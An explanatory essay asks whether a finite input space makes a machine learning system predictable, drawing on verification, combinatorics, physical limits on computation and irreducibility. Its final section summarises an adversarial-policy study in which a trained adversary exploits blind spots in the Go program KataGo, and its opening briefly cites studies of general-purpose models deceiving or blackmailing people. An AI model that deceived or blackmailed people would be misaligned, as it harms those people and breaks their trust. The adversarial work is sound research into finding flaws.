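# Does a finite input space make a machine learning system predictable?

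## What is claimed, and what it would take for it to be true

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its input space is the set of all inputs it can receive. That set is finite if someone could in principle list all its members, such as the settings of three on-off switches, or the images on a grid of pixels that each take one of 256 brightness values. A behaviour table for such a system would pair every input with the system's output. The table would be finite and would include everything the system can do. The claim is that the system's behaviour is therefore bounded and that people can foresee it.

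The everyday claim is roughly that if a system has few variables, with few values each, you know what it can do. People rely on something like it whenever they trust a narrow system more than a general one. In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) argued that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and the driving systems of the robotaxi company Waymo will not deceive or blackmail anyone the way general-purpose models have in studies, because "their operating parameters are much narrower". This version of the claim is fairly modest, since Marcus rules out some kinds of misbehaviour but does not claim that anyone knows everything a driving system will do. "Narrow" also does not mean "few inputs" here, since a driving system takes in camera images, and nobody could list all the possible ones.

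A sharper version is much older. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described what he called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. Two small tables describe the wheel completely. One gives the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting, and the other gives the state of the lamp for each position. Anyone who has the tables, the starting position and the sequence of lever settings can work out everything the wheel will do. Turing held that such tables exist for any machine with finitely many states, and that with the table one can predict the machine. (In the same paper he admitted that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency".)

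Twenty years later, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) called the same idea naive. His university had bought a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he wondered how anyone could be sure that the circuit was correct. The number of possible multiplications is finite, 2^54, but at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

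Turing and Dijkstra agree that the table exists. Turing asked what a digital computer could imitate given enough speed and storage, and for that purpose the table only had to exist. Dijkstra wanted to know whether a particular circuit worked. Most people who ask whether a machine learning system is predictable have a question like Dijkstra's, and they need more than a finite list of cases to answer it.

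### A network small enough to write out

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a network as a graph of simple operations that together compute one function from numbers to numbers. A typical node, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds the results and another constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Albarghouthi's smallest example computes max(0, 2x + 1), so an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −3 gives 0. Larger networks stack neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

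Training sets a network's weights. Developers commonly leave the weights unchanged after training, and research on proving properties of networks normally assumes that they are fixed. For example, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, state that they consider only networks with fixed weights. Such a network does the same arithmetic every time, so the same input leads to the same output.

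Suppose a gate has two request buttons, x1 and x2, and a hold switch, x3. Each is either 0 or 1. A single ReLU neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 computes max(0, x1 + x2 − x3). The system outputs 1 (open the gate) if the result is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 + x2 − x3 | after ReLU | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
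| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

That is the whole behaviour table, and the output is 1 in four of its eight rows. Filling in the table by running the system on each input is called enumeration.

Knowing the input space is not enough to produce this table. Each of the eight rows could hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions from three bits to one bit, and knowing that the gate has three switches doesn't rule out any of them. The weights determine which function the gate computes. For example, changing the weight on the hold switch from −1 to −2 flips the last row to 0 and leaves the other seven unchanged.

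That last row matters if the person who installed the gate believed that the hold switch keeps it shut. "Whenever x3 is 1, the output is 0" is a property, or specification, which is an exact statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Albarghouthi writes properties in two parts, a precondition that picks out the inputs (here, x3 is 1) and a postcondition that the outputs must meet (here, the output is 0). Verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or finding an input that breaks it, called a counterexample. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, 2019) describes this as mapping the set of allowed inputs through the network and checking whether any of the results falls in the set of undesirable outputs. The input 1, 1, 1 is a counterexample to the hold switch property because it opens the gate.

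Another property, that the gate opens whenever x1 is 1 and x3 is 0, does hold. We can check this by reading the two matching rows of the table, or by using the weights. The sum in this case is 1 + x2, which is at least 1 whatever x2 is. With eight rows, the second method saves almost no work, but it is a different kind of check because it doesn't require running the system.

Language models fit the same scheme on a larger scale. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that after the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The software around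 the model then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So a row in a language model's behaviour table pairs one sequence of tokens with a probability distribution over the next token.

### Four things that "bounded" can mean

Much of the appeal of the claim comes from the word "bounded", which people use for at least four different things:

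- The outputs lie in a known range.
- A finite behaviour table exists.
- Some property holds in every row of the table.
- Someone knows that the property holds in every row.

A known output range is easy to get and does not require a finite input space. The sigmoid, another common activation function, is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Since e^(−x) is positive for each of the infinitely many real numbers x, the denominator is always greater than 1 and the output is always between 0 and 1. But knowing the range may not tell us anything we care about. A network with a sigmoid output could control a car's brakes, with 0 for no braking and 1 for full braking. Its output would stay in range both when it braked hard on an empty motorway and when it failed to brake for a pedestrian.

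If each input has a fixed output, a finite input space guarantees that a finite table can describe the system's behaviour. This guarantee gives no information about which outputs the table contains. All 256 functions of three bits have finite tables, including the one that opens the gate only when the hold switch is on.

A finite input space is neither sufficient nor necessary for a property to hold for every input. With a weight of −1 on the hold switch, the gate can open during a hold, but with a weight of −2 it can't, although the input space is the same. A property can also hold over an infinite input space, where no finite table exists. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses a small network with two real-valued inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each. The second hidden layer outputs z3 and z4, and the network's final outputs are y1 = z3 and y2 = −2·z3 − z4.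 Because z3 and z4 come out of ReLUs, neither can be negative, so y1 is never below zero and y2 is never above it. This means y1 is at least as large as y2 for every pair of real inputs.

A property can hold for every input without anyone knowing that it does. Dijkstra's multiplier may have given the right product in all 2^54 rows, but sampling a negligible fraction of them could not convince him that it did. Anyone who infers "we know what it will do" from "there are only finitely many cases" is treating the existence of a table as knowledge of its contents. This inference is harmless for the gate, which is perhaps why it seems harmless in general.

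### The argument, premise by premise

Showing that a finite input space makes a system's behaviour bounded and foreseeable in a useful sense requires something like the following argument.

1. All the inputs that the system can receive belong to a known finite set.
2. Each input has a fixed output, or a fixed distribution over outputs.

For a finite input space to make a machine learning system predictable, a finite behaviour table must exist, and someone must be able to fill it in, or prove a statement about all its rows, with the resources available. Someone must also be able to state which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and acceptable outputs must have acceptable effects.

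   So the system's behaviour is bounded and foreseeable.

Premise 1 requires the set of inputs to be finite and somebody to know what is in it, which includes knowing that nothing else reaches the system. For the gate, the inputs are the settings of three switches, and there must be no fourth wire. For a language model, they are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, no longer than the context window. If the system keeps anything in memory between inputs, the contents of that memory have to count as part of the input. In Turing's wheel, what the lamp does next depends on both the lever setting and the wheel position, so each of their six combinations counts as a separate input.

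Premise 2 is that the system stays the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary defines a locked model as one that provides the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. In a discussion paper on medical software, the FDA notes that a system that keeps learning after its release may come to respond to the same inputs with a different output from the one the agency originally cleared. A table for such a system would describe it only until its next update.

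The words "or a fixed distribution" cover systems that involve chance. Turing allowed for computers with an instruction to throw a die and store the result. For these, and for language models that draw their next token at random, premise 2 requires only that the probabilities stay fixed for each input. The table then determines how probable each reply is, but not which one the model will give. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken from the row for the text so far.

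We can conclude from the first two premises alone that the table exists, without running or inspecting anything. Only these two premises directly involve finiteness. The others concern computing resources, the people who judge the system, and the world around it.

There are two ways to satisfy premise 3. One is enumeration, as with the eight rows of the gate, and the other is proof from the structure of the system, as with the observation that 1 + x2 is at least 1. Dijkstra thought that only proof was open to him and that he should stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Either method must be tractable, meaning that someone can actually obtain the time and memory it requires.

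Premise 4 requires that somebody has produced a set of properties that covers what matters in the use at hand. This is easy to overlook because in simple cases, such as checking a multiplier, the right answers are obvious. Many learned systems have no such definition of a right answer. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in an image correctly, which is why people use a trained network in the first place. People can often write down a partial requirement. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre, with the lowest score winning. If the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500. Finding requirements like this takes an expert on collision avoidance, who may still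 miss some cases, and Albarghouthi is among those who consider specification harder than verification.

Premise 5 is that nothing between the output and its consequences turns an acceptable output into an unacceptable event. A property of the kind Albarghouthi describes relates only inputs and outputs. His example is a robot that must not output "right" when there is an obstacle to its right. Even if the network meets this requirement, the sensors still have to register the obstacle and the motors still have to do what the output indicates. In the case of the gate, a 1 in the last column opens it, but no column records whether a child is standing behind it.

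Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion needs one qualification. Premises 3 and 4 guarantee that someone can check the table against the requirements, but the system can fail that check. The gate with a weight of −1 on its hold switch satisfies both premises, since its table is complete and the requirement about the hold switch is exact, yet checking it produces a counterexample, so its behaviour is foreseeable but wrong. To keep the behaviour within acceptable limits, somebody also has to change the weight to −2 and run the check again.

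## How many inputs a finite input space holds

The gate has eight inputs because each of its three switches doubles the count. In general, each value of one variable can go with every combination of the others' values, so the number of inputs is the product of the numbers of values the variables can take. If there are n variables with k values each, there are k^n inputs. Computer scientists call this exponential growth the combinatorial explosion. A gate with 10 switches would have 1,024 inputs, one with 20 about a million, and one with 30 about a billion.

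The number of possible behaviour tables grows even faster. A table has one row for each of the k^n inputs, and each row can hold any of m outputs regardless of the other rows, so there are m^(k^n) possible tables. For a gate whose output is 0 or 1, each extra switch doubles the number of rows and squares the number of tables.

| Switches | Inputs (rows) | Possible tables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
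| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

Suppose someone tests the gate with 10 switches on 1,000 of its 1,024 inputs. That leaves 24 rows untested, so 2^24 possible tables, almost 17 million, match every result so far. Anyone who infers the untested rows from the tested ones must therefore rely on something other than the table being finite.

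Knowing the network's design narrows the set of possible input-output tables much more. Take a small classifier that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes and has 100,000 weights of 32 bits each. The weights have 2^3,200,000 possible settings, so networks of this design can compute at most about 10^963,296 different functions. There are 10 to the power of 10^1,888 possible tables that assign one of the ten classes to each image. The design therefore rules out almost every table without any testing, but too many remain for anyone to check them all.

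### From one number to a context window

The formula k^n gives the following sizes for some common kinds of input.

| Input | Calculation | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 2^32 | about 4.3 billion |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2^64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Greyscale image, 28 by 28 pixels | 256^784 | about 10^1,888 |
| Text for a language model with 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048 | 50,257^2,048 | about 10^9,628 |
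| Colour image with 150,528 pixel values | 256^150,528 | about 10^362,507 |
| Text of 922,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000^922,000 | about 10^4,610,000 |

The small greyscale image is the usual format for experiments with handwritten digits. The colour image is 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, with three colour values per pixel. Both are far smaller than a typical photograph.

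The vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the window of 2,048 belong to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The table counts only texts that fill the window, but including shorter ones would add just 0.002%. Each row of GPT-3's behaviour table holds 50,257 probabilities. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a process that jumps at random between token sequences, and puts the total number of these probabilities at about 10^9,632. GPT-3's training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so training covered almost none of them. The paper also describes a model's possible inputs as "enumerable", which is true in the sense that a complete list exists. For a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, the researchers could go through the whole list, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 entries.

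Context windows have since grown several hundredfold. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The last row of the table combines that limit with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the size that *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives for the older model GPT-4. The resulting figure is rough because the newer model's vocabulary may differ, and it counts only text inputs, though the model also accepts images. Written out in digits, the figure would fill about 1,500 pages.

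### What a computer could get through

A computer that evaluates a system on a billion inputs a second can cover about 3.2 × 10^16 inputs in a year, or roughly 2^55. That speed is generous for anything but a very small network. At that rate, testing every input takes about four seconds for a system that takes one 32-bit number and 585 years for a system that takes two. A thousand computers working in parallel could test the two-number system in seven months, so two 32-bit numbers are near the limit of what can be enumerated. Testing every possible value of the 28 by 28 image would take about 10^1,872 years, or 10^1,869 years with a thousand computers.

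At a billion multiplications a second, a single computer would now take about seven months to test all 2^54 cases of the multiplier that Dijkstra considered hopeless to test. His estimate of 10,000 years depended on the hardware of the 1960s. Doubling the speed adds only one bit to the input that can be tested in the same time. Going from tens of microseconds per multiplication to a billionth of a second is a speed-up of more than ten thousand, which adds about 14 bits. Processors now multiply 64-bit integers, and two of those have 2^128 combinations, which would take about 10^22 years to test at a billion a second. Dijkstra expected something like this, since he observed that people adjust the size of the problems they take on to the machines they have.

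He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is too strong in general, because eight tests are enough to show whether the gate has any bugs. It does hold for systems with more inputs than anyone can test, and the table above suggests that these include nearly every system that takes images or text.

One might still hope for a much better computer. Eight years before Dijkstra's notes, Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, tried to work out how fast any computer could possibly be. He conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. The argument runs as follows:

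- A machine has to represent information physically, and Bremermann supposed that it does so with energy levels.
- A machine of mass m has at most the energy mc^2, by Einstein's equation.
- By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as Bremermann read it, a measurement that lasts a time Δt cannot determine an energy more finely than h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant.
- The machine can therefore divide its energy into at most mc^2Δt/h distinguishable portions in that time, and each portion can carry one bit.

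For one gram and one second, this comes to about 1.4 × 10^47 bits, which Bremermann rounded up. He then imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10^27 grams, running for the age of the Earth, which he took to be at most 10^10 years. It could process about 4 × 10^92 bits, which he rounded up to 10^93. If checking an input takes at least one bit of processing, this computer could not check every possible input to a system that takes 309 yes-or-no values, since 2^309 is slightly more than 10^93. A black-and-white picture of 18 by 18 cells has 324 such values.

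The number 309 is approximate. Bremermann's example of an impossible search has 300 binary variables, although by his figures the Earth-sized computer could finish it in about 50 million years.

The physics is also open to challenge. Bremermann called his result a conjecture, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, describes the validity of his treatment as largely disputed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd reports that critics have faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd interprets the principle as setting a minimum time for a system to change into a state fully distinguishable from its present one, rather than a minimum time for measuring energy accurately. From a related result about average energy, he derived a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. Despite its flawed derivation, Bremermann's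 figure for the same mass, 2 × 10^50 bits per second, is within a factor of three of Lloyd's, though one counts bits and the other operations.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, raised a problem for both. He described quantum systems that carry out a computation of any length while passing through only a small, constant number of fully distinguishable states. Such a system can perform arbitrarily many steps per second for a given energy. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a limit also requires other assumptions, such as how densely a machine can pack information and how fast information can travel.

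Bremermann's limit is not an established law of physics, and its exact value should not be relied on heavily. This hardly matters for enumeration, because the number of yes-or-no inputs a computer can handle grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations it can perform. If Bremermann's figure were too low by a factor of 10^30, the threshold would rise from 309 inputs to about 409. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations so far. At one operation per case, that would cover 398 yes-or-no inputs, while the 28 by 28 greyscale image corresponds to 6,272.

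These limits apply to going through cases one at a time. Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not solve pattern recognition, and networks now recognise images without going through every possible image. But checking such a network on every possible image is still subject to these limits.

### Most inputs never occur

Almost all of these inputs are noise. A random setting of 784 pixels looks like static, and a random string of tokens is gibberish. Nobody will submit them, so perhaps it doesn't matter how the system would handle them. The nominal input space, meaning everything the system can accept, may be astronomically large while the set of inputs it will realistically receive is manageable.

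Pethkar and colleagues argue that only a small share of token sequences are meaningful, contrasting "The cat sat on the mat" with the same words in a jumbled order. For a vocabulary of T tokens, they estimate that there are roughly T × b^(K−1) meaningful texts of K tokens. The first token can be anything in the vocabulary, but each later one has only about b plausible options. They call b the effective branching factor of language, and it is much smaller than T.

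Their experiments also allow a rough guess at b. They measured how well seven openly available language models predict text from Wikipedia. The measure is the average loss per token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The losses ranged from 2.42 to 2.86. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models were about as uncertain as someone choosing among 11 to 17 equally likely tokens (e^2.42 ≈ 11 and e^2.86 ≈ 17). The real branching factor is probably lower, since some of that uncertainty comes from the models' own shortcomings, so it is worth trying much smaller values too. For GPT-3's vocabulary and window, the estimate gives:

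| Branching factor b | Realistic texts of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|
| 50,257 (no restriction) | about 10^9,628 |
| 17 | about 10^2,523 |
| 11 | about 10^2,136 |
| 2 | about 10^621 |
| 1.1 | about 10^89 |

The objection is right that nearly all inputs are noise. With b = 11, fewer than one in 10^7,000 of the nominal inputs is realistic. But the number of realistic texts still grows exponentially with length, because each further token multiplies it by b instead of T. At this length, the number would fall below Bremermann's 10^93 only if the branching factor were about 1.1 or lower, which would mean that the preceding text almost always determined the next token. With b = 11, the number of realistic texts passes 10^93 at 86 tokens, about a paragraph. Going through all the realistic texts of only 13 tokens would take about five years at a billion a second.

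A realistic picture of a handwritten 7 can have 784 pixels, each set to one of 256 brightness levels. If each pixel either keeps its brightness or changes by one level, there are at least 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236, because every pixel can change in at least one direction. They would all look like the same 7 to a person, and each is as realistic as the original. A network receives them as different inputs, and the count does not guarantee that it gives them all the same output.

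Even if the realistic inputs were few, somebody would have to identify them in advance. Dijkstra made this point about his multiplier, which in its whole working life would carry out practically none of the multiplications it could do. He argued that people still want every one of them to be right because they don't know beforehand which few they will ask for. Users of a language model likewise can't list next year's questions. For images, listing the realistic pictures of a 7 would also require a rule that decides which arrangements of pixels count as one, and nobody can write that rule down any more than the one for Albarghouthi's cats. A trained filter that rejects unrealistic inputs would not solve this problem, because it has to accept or reject every nominal input and so has a behaviour table as long as the one it was meant to shorten.

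Unrealistic inputs can also occur in practice. A camera can fail and produce static, and anyone who wants a language model to misbehave can type gibberish.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by restricting the inputs a system accepts. For aircraft collision avoidance, for example, researchers have rounded a few sensor readings to a coarse grid. This works when a few numbers describe the situation well enough, which they rarely do for a photograph or a page of text.

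## Predictable in principle and predictable in practice

Someone can accept all of these numbers and still hold that a finite system is predictable in principle. A list with 10^1,888 rows does have a last row. Whether this is a good reply depends on what "predictable" means, and the word covers at least five things. They are easiest to separate for one definite question about a system, such as "What does the gate output for 1, 0, 1?" or "Does any input open the gate during a hold?" The answer to such a question can be:

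- *determined*: the system and its inputs fix the answer;
- *computable*: some procedure would reach the answer in finitely many steps;
- *physically computable*: a computer that obeys the laws of physics could finish such a procedure;
- *cheaper than running*: someone can get the answer with less work than running the system on every input that the question covers;
- *known*: somebody has the answer.

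A physically computable answer is also computable, and a computable answer is determined. People can know an answer from running the system, even without a method that takes less computation. A method that cuts 10^1,888 steps to 10^1,000 takes less computation than running the system but is still hopeless. Physical computability is a much weaker requirement than tractability, since it allows a computer the size of the Earth.

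If a finite system's behaviour is determined, it is also computable, because a program can store the whole behaviour table and look up each answer. This is true even of a table that somebody filled in by rolling dice. The answer to a single yes-or-no question is also computable, since either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, though perhaps nobody can tell which.

Chess is an old example of this. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. The modern argument works backwards from the final positions, each marked with its result. A position with White to move is marked as a win for White if at least one move leads to a White win, a win for Black if every move leads to a Black win, and otherwise a draw. The same rule applies when Black is to move, with the colours swapped.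 Since the rules don't let a game go on forever, the marks eventually reach the starting position.

This is a complete method, but nobody has carried it out. The number of legal positions is usually estimated at about 10^44, and going through them at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10^27 years. Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could do it, so doing so doesn't obviously violate physical law. The value of chess is therefore determined, computable and probably physically computable, but it is still unknown.

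### Knowing the rules and knowing what follows from them

The best-known description of perfect prediction is from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every body at one moment. If it could also analyse all this information, nothing in the future would be uncertain to it. People living in a deterministic world would not have this information, or the ability to work out its consequences, just because their world is deterministic.

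Turing made a similar point in reply to Ada Lovelace, who had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. One version of her objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing attributed this view to the false assumption that when someone learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He allowed that the assumption is often useful, and it does little harm with his wheel or the gate. But the machines he used could still surprise him, because nobody had worked out the tables that would have made them predictable.

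Philosophers call a formal version of this assumption logical omniscience. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) explains that most formal accounts of knowledge include rules such as "if you know P and you know Q, then you know P and Q". Anyone who obeyed all such rules would know everything that follows from what they know, which no real person does. They would know the outcome of chess under perfect play as soon as they learned how the pieces move, and every row of a network's behaviour table as soon as they saw the weights.

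It is harder to say what people know instead. Aaronson takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but are likely to be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowledge is often closer to having a method than having a list of facts. Knowing Spanish, for example, means being able to answer a very large range of questions in a reasonable amount of time.

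Networks have a similar asymmetry. Someone with the weights can find a network's output for a given image by running it, which usually takes a fraction of a second. Finding out whether any image at all produces a certain wrong output is more like factoring. The weights determine both answers, but having them gives a quick method only for the first.

### A table of every sensible conversation

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose behaviour table somebody has filled in. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block starts from the finite set of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. A large team picks out the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sense, and the machine stores these on tape. When an interrogator types sentence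 A, the machine searches for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B, C and types out its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine replies sensibly for an hour whatever the interrogator types, yet Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. (A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, gives away its lack of intelligence.)

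*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a way to reduce computing to a minimum by using enough memory. Anyone with a copy of Block's tape could look up which replies the machine might give to any remark, but only because a team had already worked out all those replies. A trained network comes with no such table, so people who want to predict its outputs would have to fill one in themselves.

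Block considered the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. He also supposed that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which gives 10^1,500 strings. He answered that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That answer seems right for his purpose, but predicting a real system requires a table that someone can build.

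Aaronson used a similar table for a different purpose. He supposed that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible history of their conversation together with the next reply. It would not fit in the observed universe, but it is finite and therefore computable. Aaronson concluded that computability alone cannot rule out a program that converses like a person. Anyone who believes that no program could do so, as he thought the physicist Roger Penrose did, has to argue that the program would need an astronomical amount of time, memory or code.

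Some philosophers and computer scientists have gone further, arguing that the size of the table matters to whether the machine has a mind. On their view, a giant table would not understand anything, but a compact program that gave the same replies would, because it could be that compact only by using abstract concepts and an ability to learn and reason. Aaronson found this argument very interesting but declined to take a position on it, and limited his own claim to resources.

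Compactness also matters for prediction, because a program far smaller than its behaviour table has to exploit some regularity in the table, and a person might use the same regularity to predict it. GPT-3 and the small image classifier are both far smaller than their tables. But people may be unable to find the regularity. Aaronson mentions pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string in which no efficient algorithm can detect a pattern. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but there are plausible candidates, and modern cryptography depends on the belief that some of them work. If they do, a short program can have outputs that look random to anyone without the seed.

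Block also described a machine that predicts without a table. It uses Newton's laws to calculate the paths of all the particles in one human body, as Laplace's intellect would for the whole universe. A table of conversations grows exponentially with their length, but this machine solves the same equations repeatedly and may need no more equipment to simulate a year than an hour. But it has to go through every step the body goes through, so it predicts the person only if it runs faster than the person does.

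### Can anyone skip the steps?

A better predictor would find a later state without computing every step before it. Some systems allow this, and simple cellular automata illustrate the difference. Each automaton here is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together in steps. In rule 110, a cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours, so the rule has eight cases, as many as the gate has inputs.

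| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 90 is just as small. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Finding a cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation means calculating 1,048,576 values, including the final one. But the same value can be found by looking up only two starting cells, because it is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to the left and right started as 1. The same shortcut works for any number of steps that is a power of two.

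Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 110. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a principle he called computational irreducibility. As *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) states it, most non-trivial systems can be simulated only in roughly as many steps as they take themselves. The paper distinguishes the claim that no shortcut exists from the claim that nobody knows one.

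Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) formally defined the idea in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Let f(n) be the state of a system after n steps. The system is irreducible if every way of computing f(n) has to follow approximately the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). "Approximately" also needs a definition, because a program might store each state in another form. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) requires the program to produce intermediate results r1, r2, r3 and so on before reaching f(n), and a second program must be able to convert each of these quickly into the corresponding state. Converting the last one may take no more than about 1/n of the time that an efficient step-by-step computation needs for all n states. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its nth state is faster than simulating it.

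The theorem doesn't identify any particular irreducible system. According to *Explaining Emergence*, nobody had yet rigorously shown that rule 110 or Langton's ant, another often-cited simple automaton, meets the definition. Wolfram's broader principle about most non-trivial systems is a conjecture. It is also somewhat unclear what would count as a shortcut, because *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents the problem.

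Even if rule 110 is irreducible, some statements about it are easy to prove. For example, if there are no 1s to the right of a certain cell at the start, there never will be. The first cell to the right of the rightmost 1 always has the neighborhood 100, which gives 0, and every cell further right has 000, which also gives 0. This proof uses two entries of the rule table and no simulation. So a system can be hard to predict in detail and still have a provable bound on its behavior.

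Irreducibility matters little for an image classifier, since each image passes through a fixed number of layers and one output never takes long to compute. It could matter more for a language model that writes a long text, since someone who wants to know how the text ends may have to generate all of it. Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem doesn't establish whether any given model requires this.

### A superhuman Go program with a weakness nobody had noticed

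In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The game has about 10^172 possible states, too many to list a program's response to each. In other respects, KataGo, a Go program with a trained network, seems a good candidate for prediction, because the game's rules are exact, the program plays far better than any human, and anyone can download it and run it on any position.

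Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, and more visits mean stronger play. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights, and it could make only legal moves in the games. The adversary started from random weights. As its results improved, it faced later versions of KataGo, and then versions with more search.

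The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that forbade such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a different weakness. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when the patched KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers judge KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched program with ten million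 visits per move, it won 72% of 50 games. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary is weak at Go and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

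KataGo's evaluation of each of those positions was fixed when its developer released the network, and anyone could have checked any one of them. But nobody knew that some of these evaluations, taken together, would lead KataGo to lose a game in a way that a beginner would avoid. Finding this out took far less computation than going through 10^172 states. Like Dijkstra's tests, however, a search of this kind can show that a flaw exists but can't prove that there are none.

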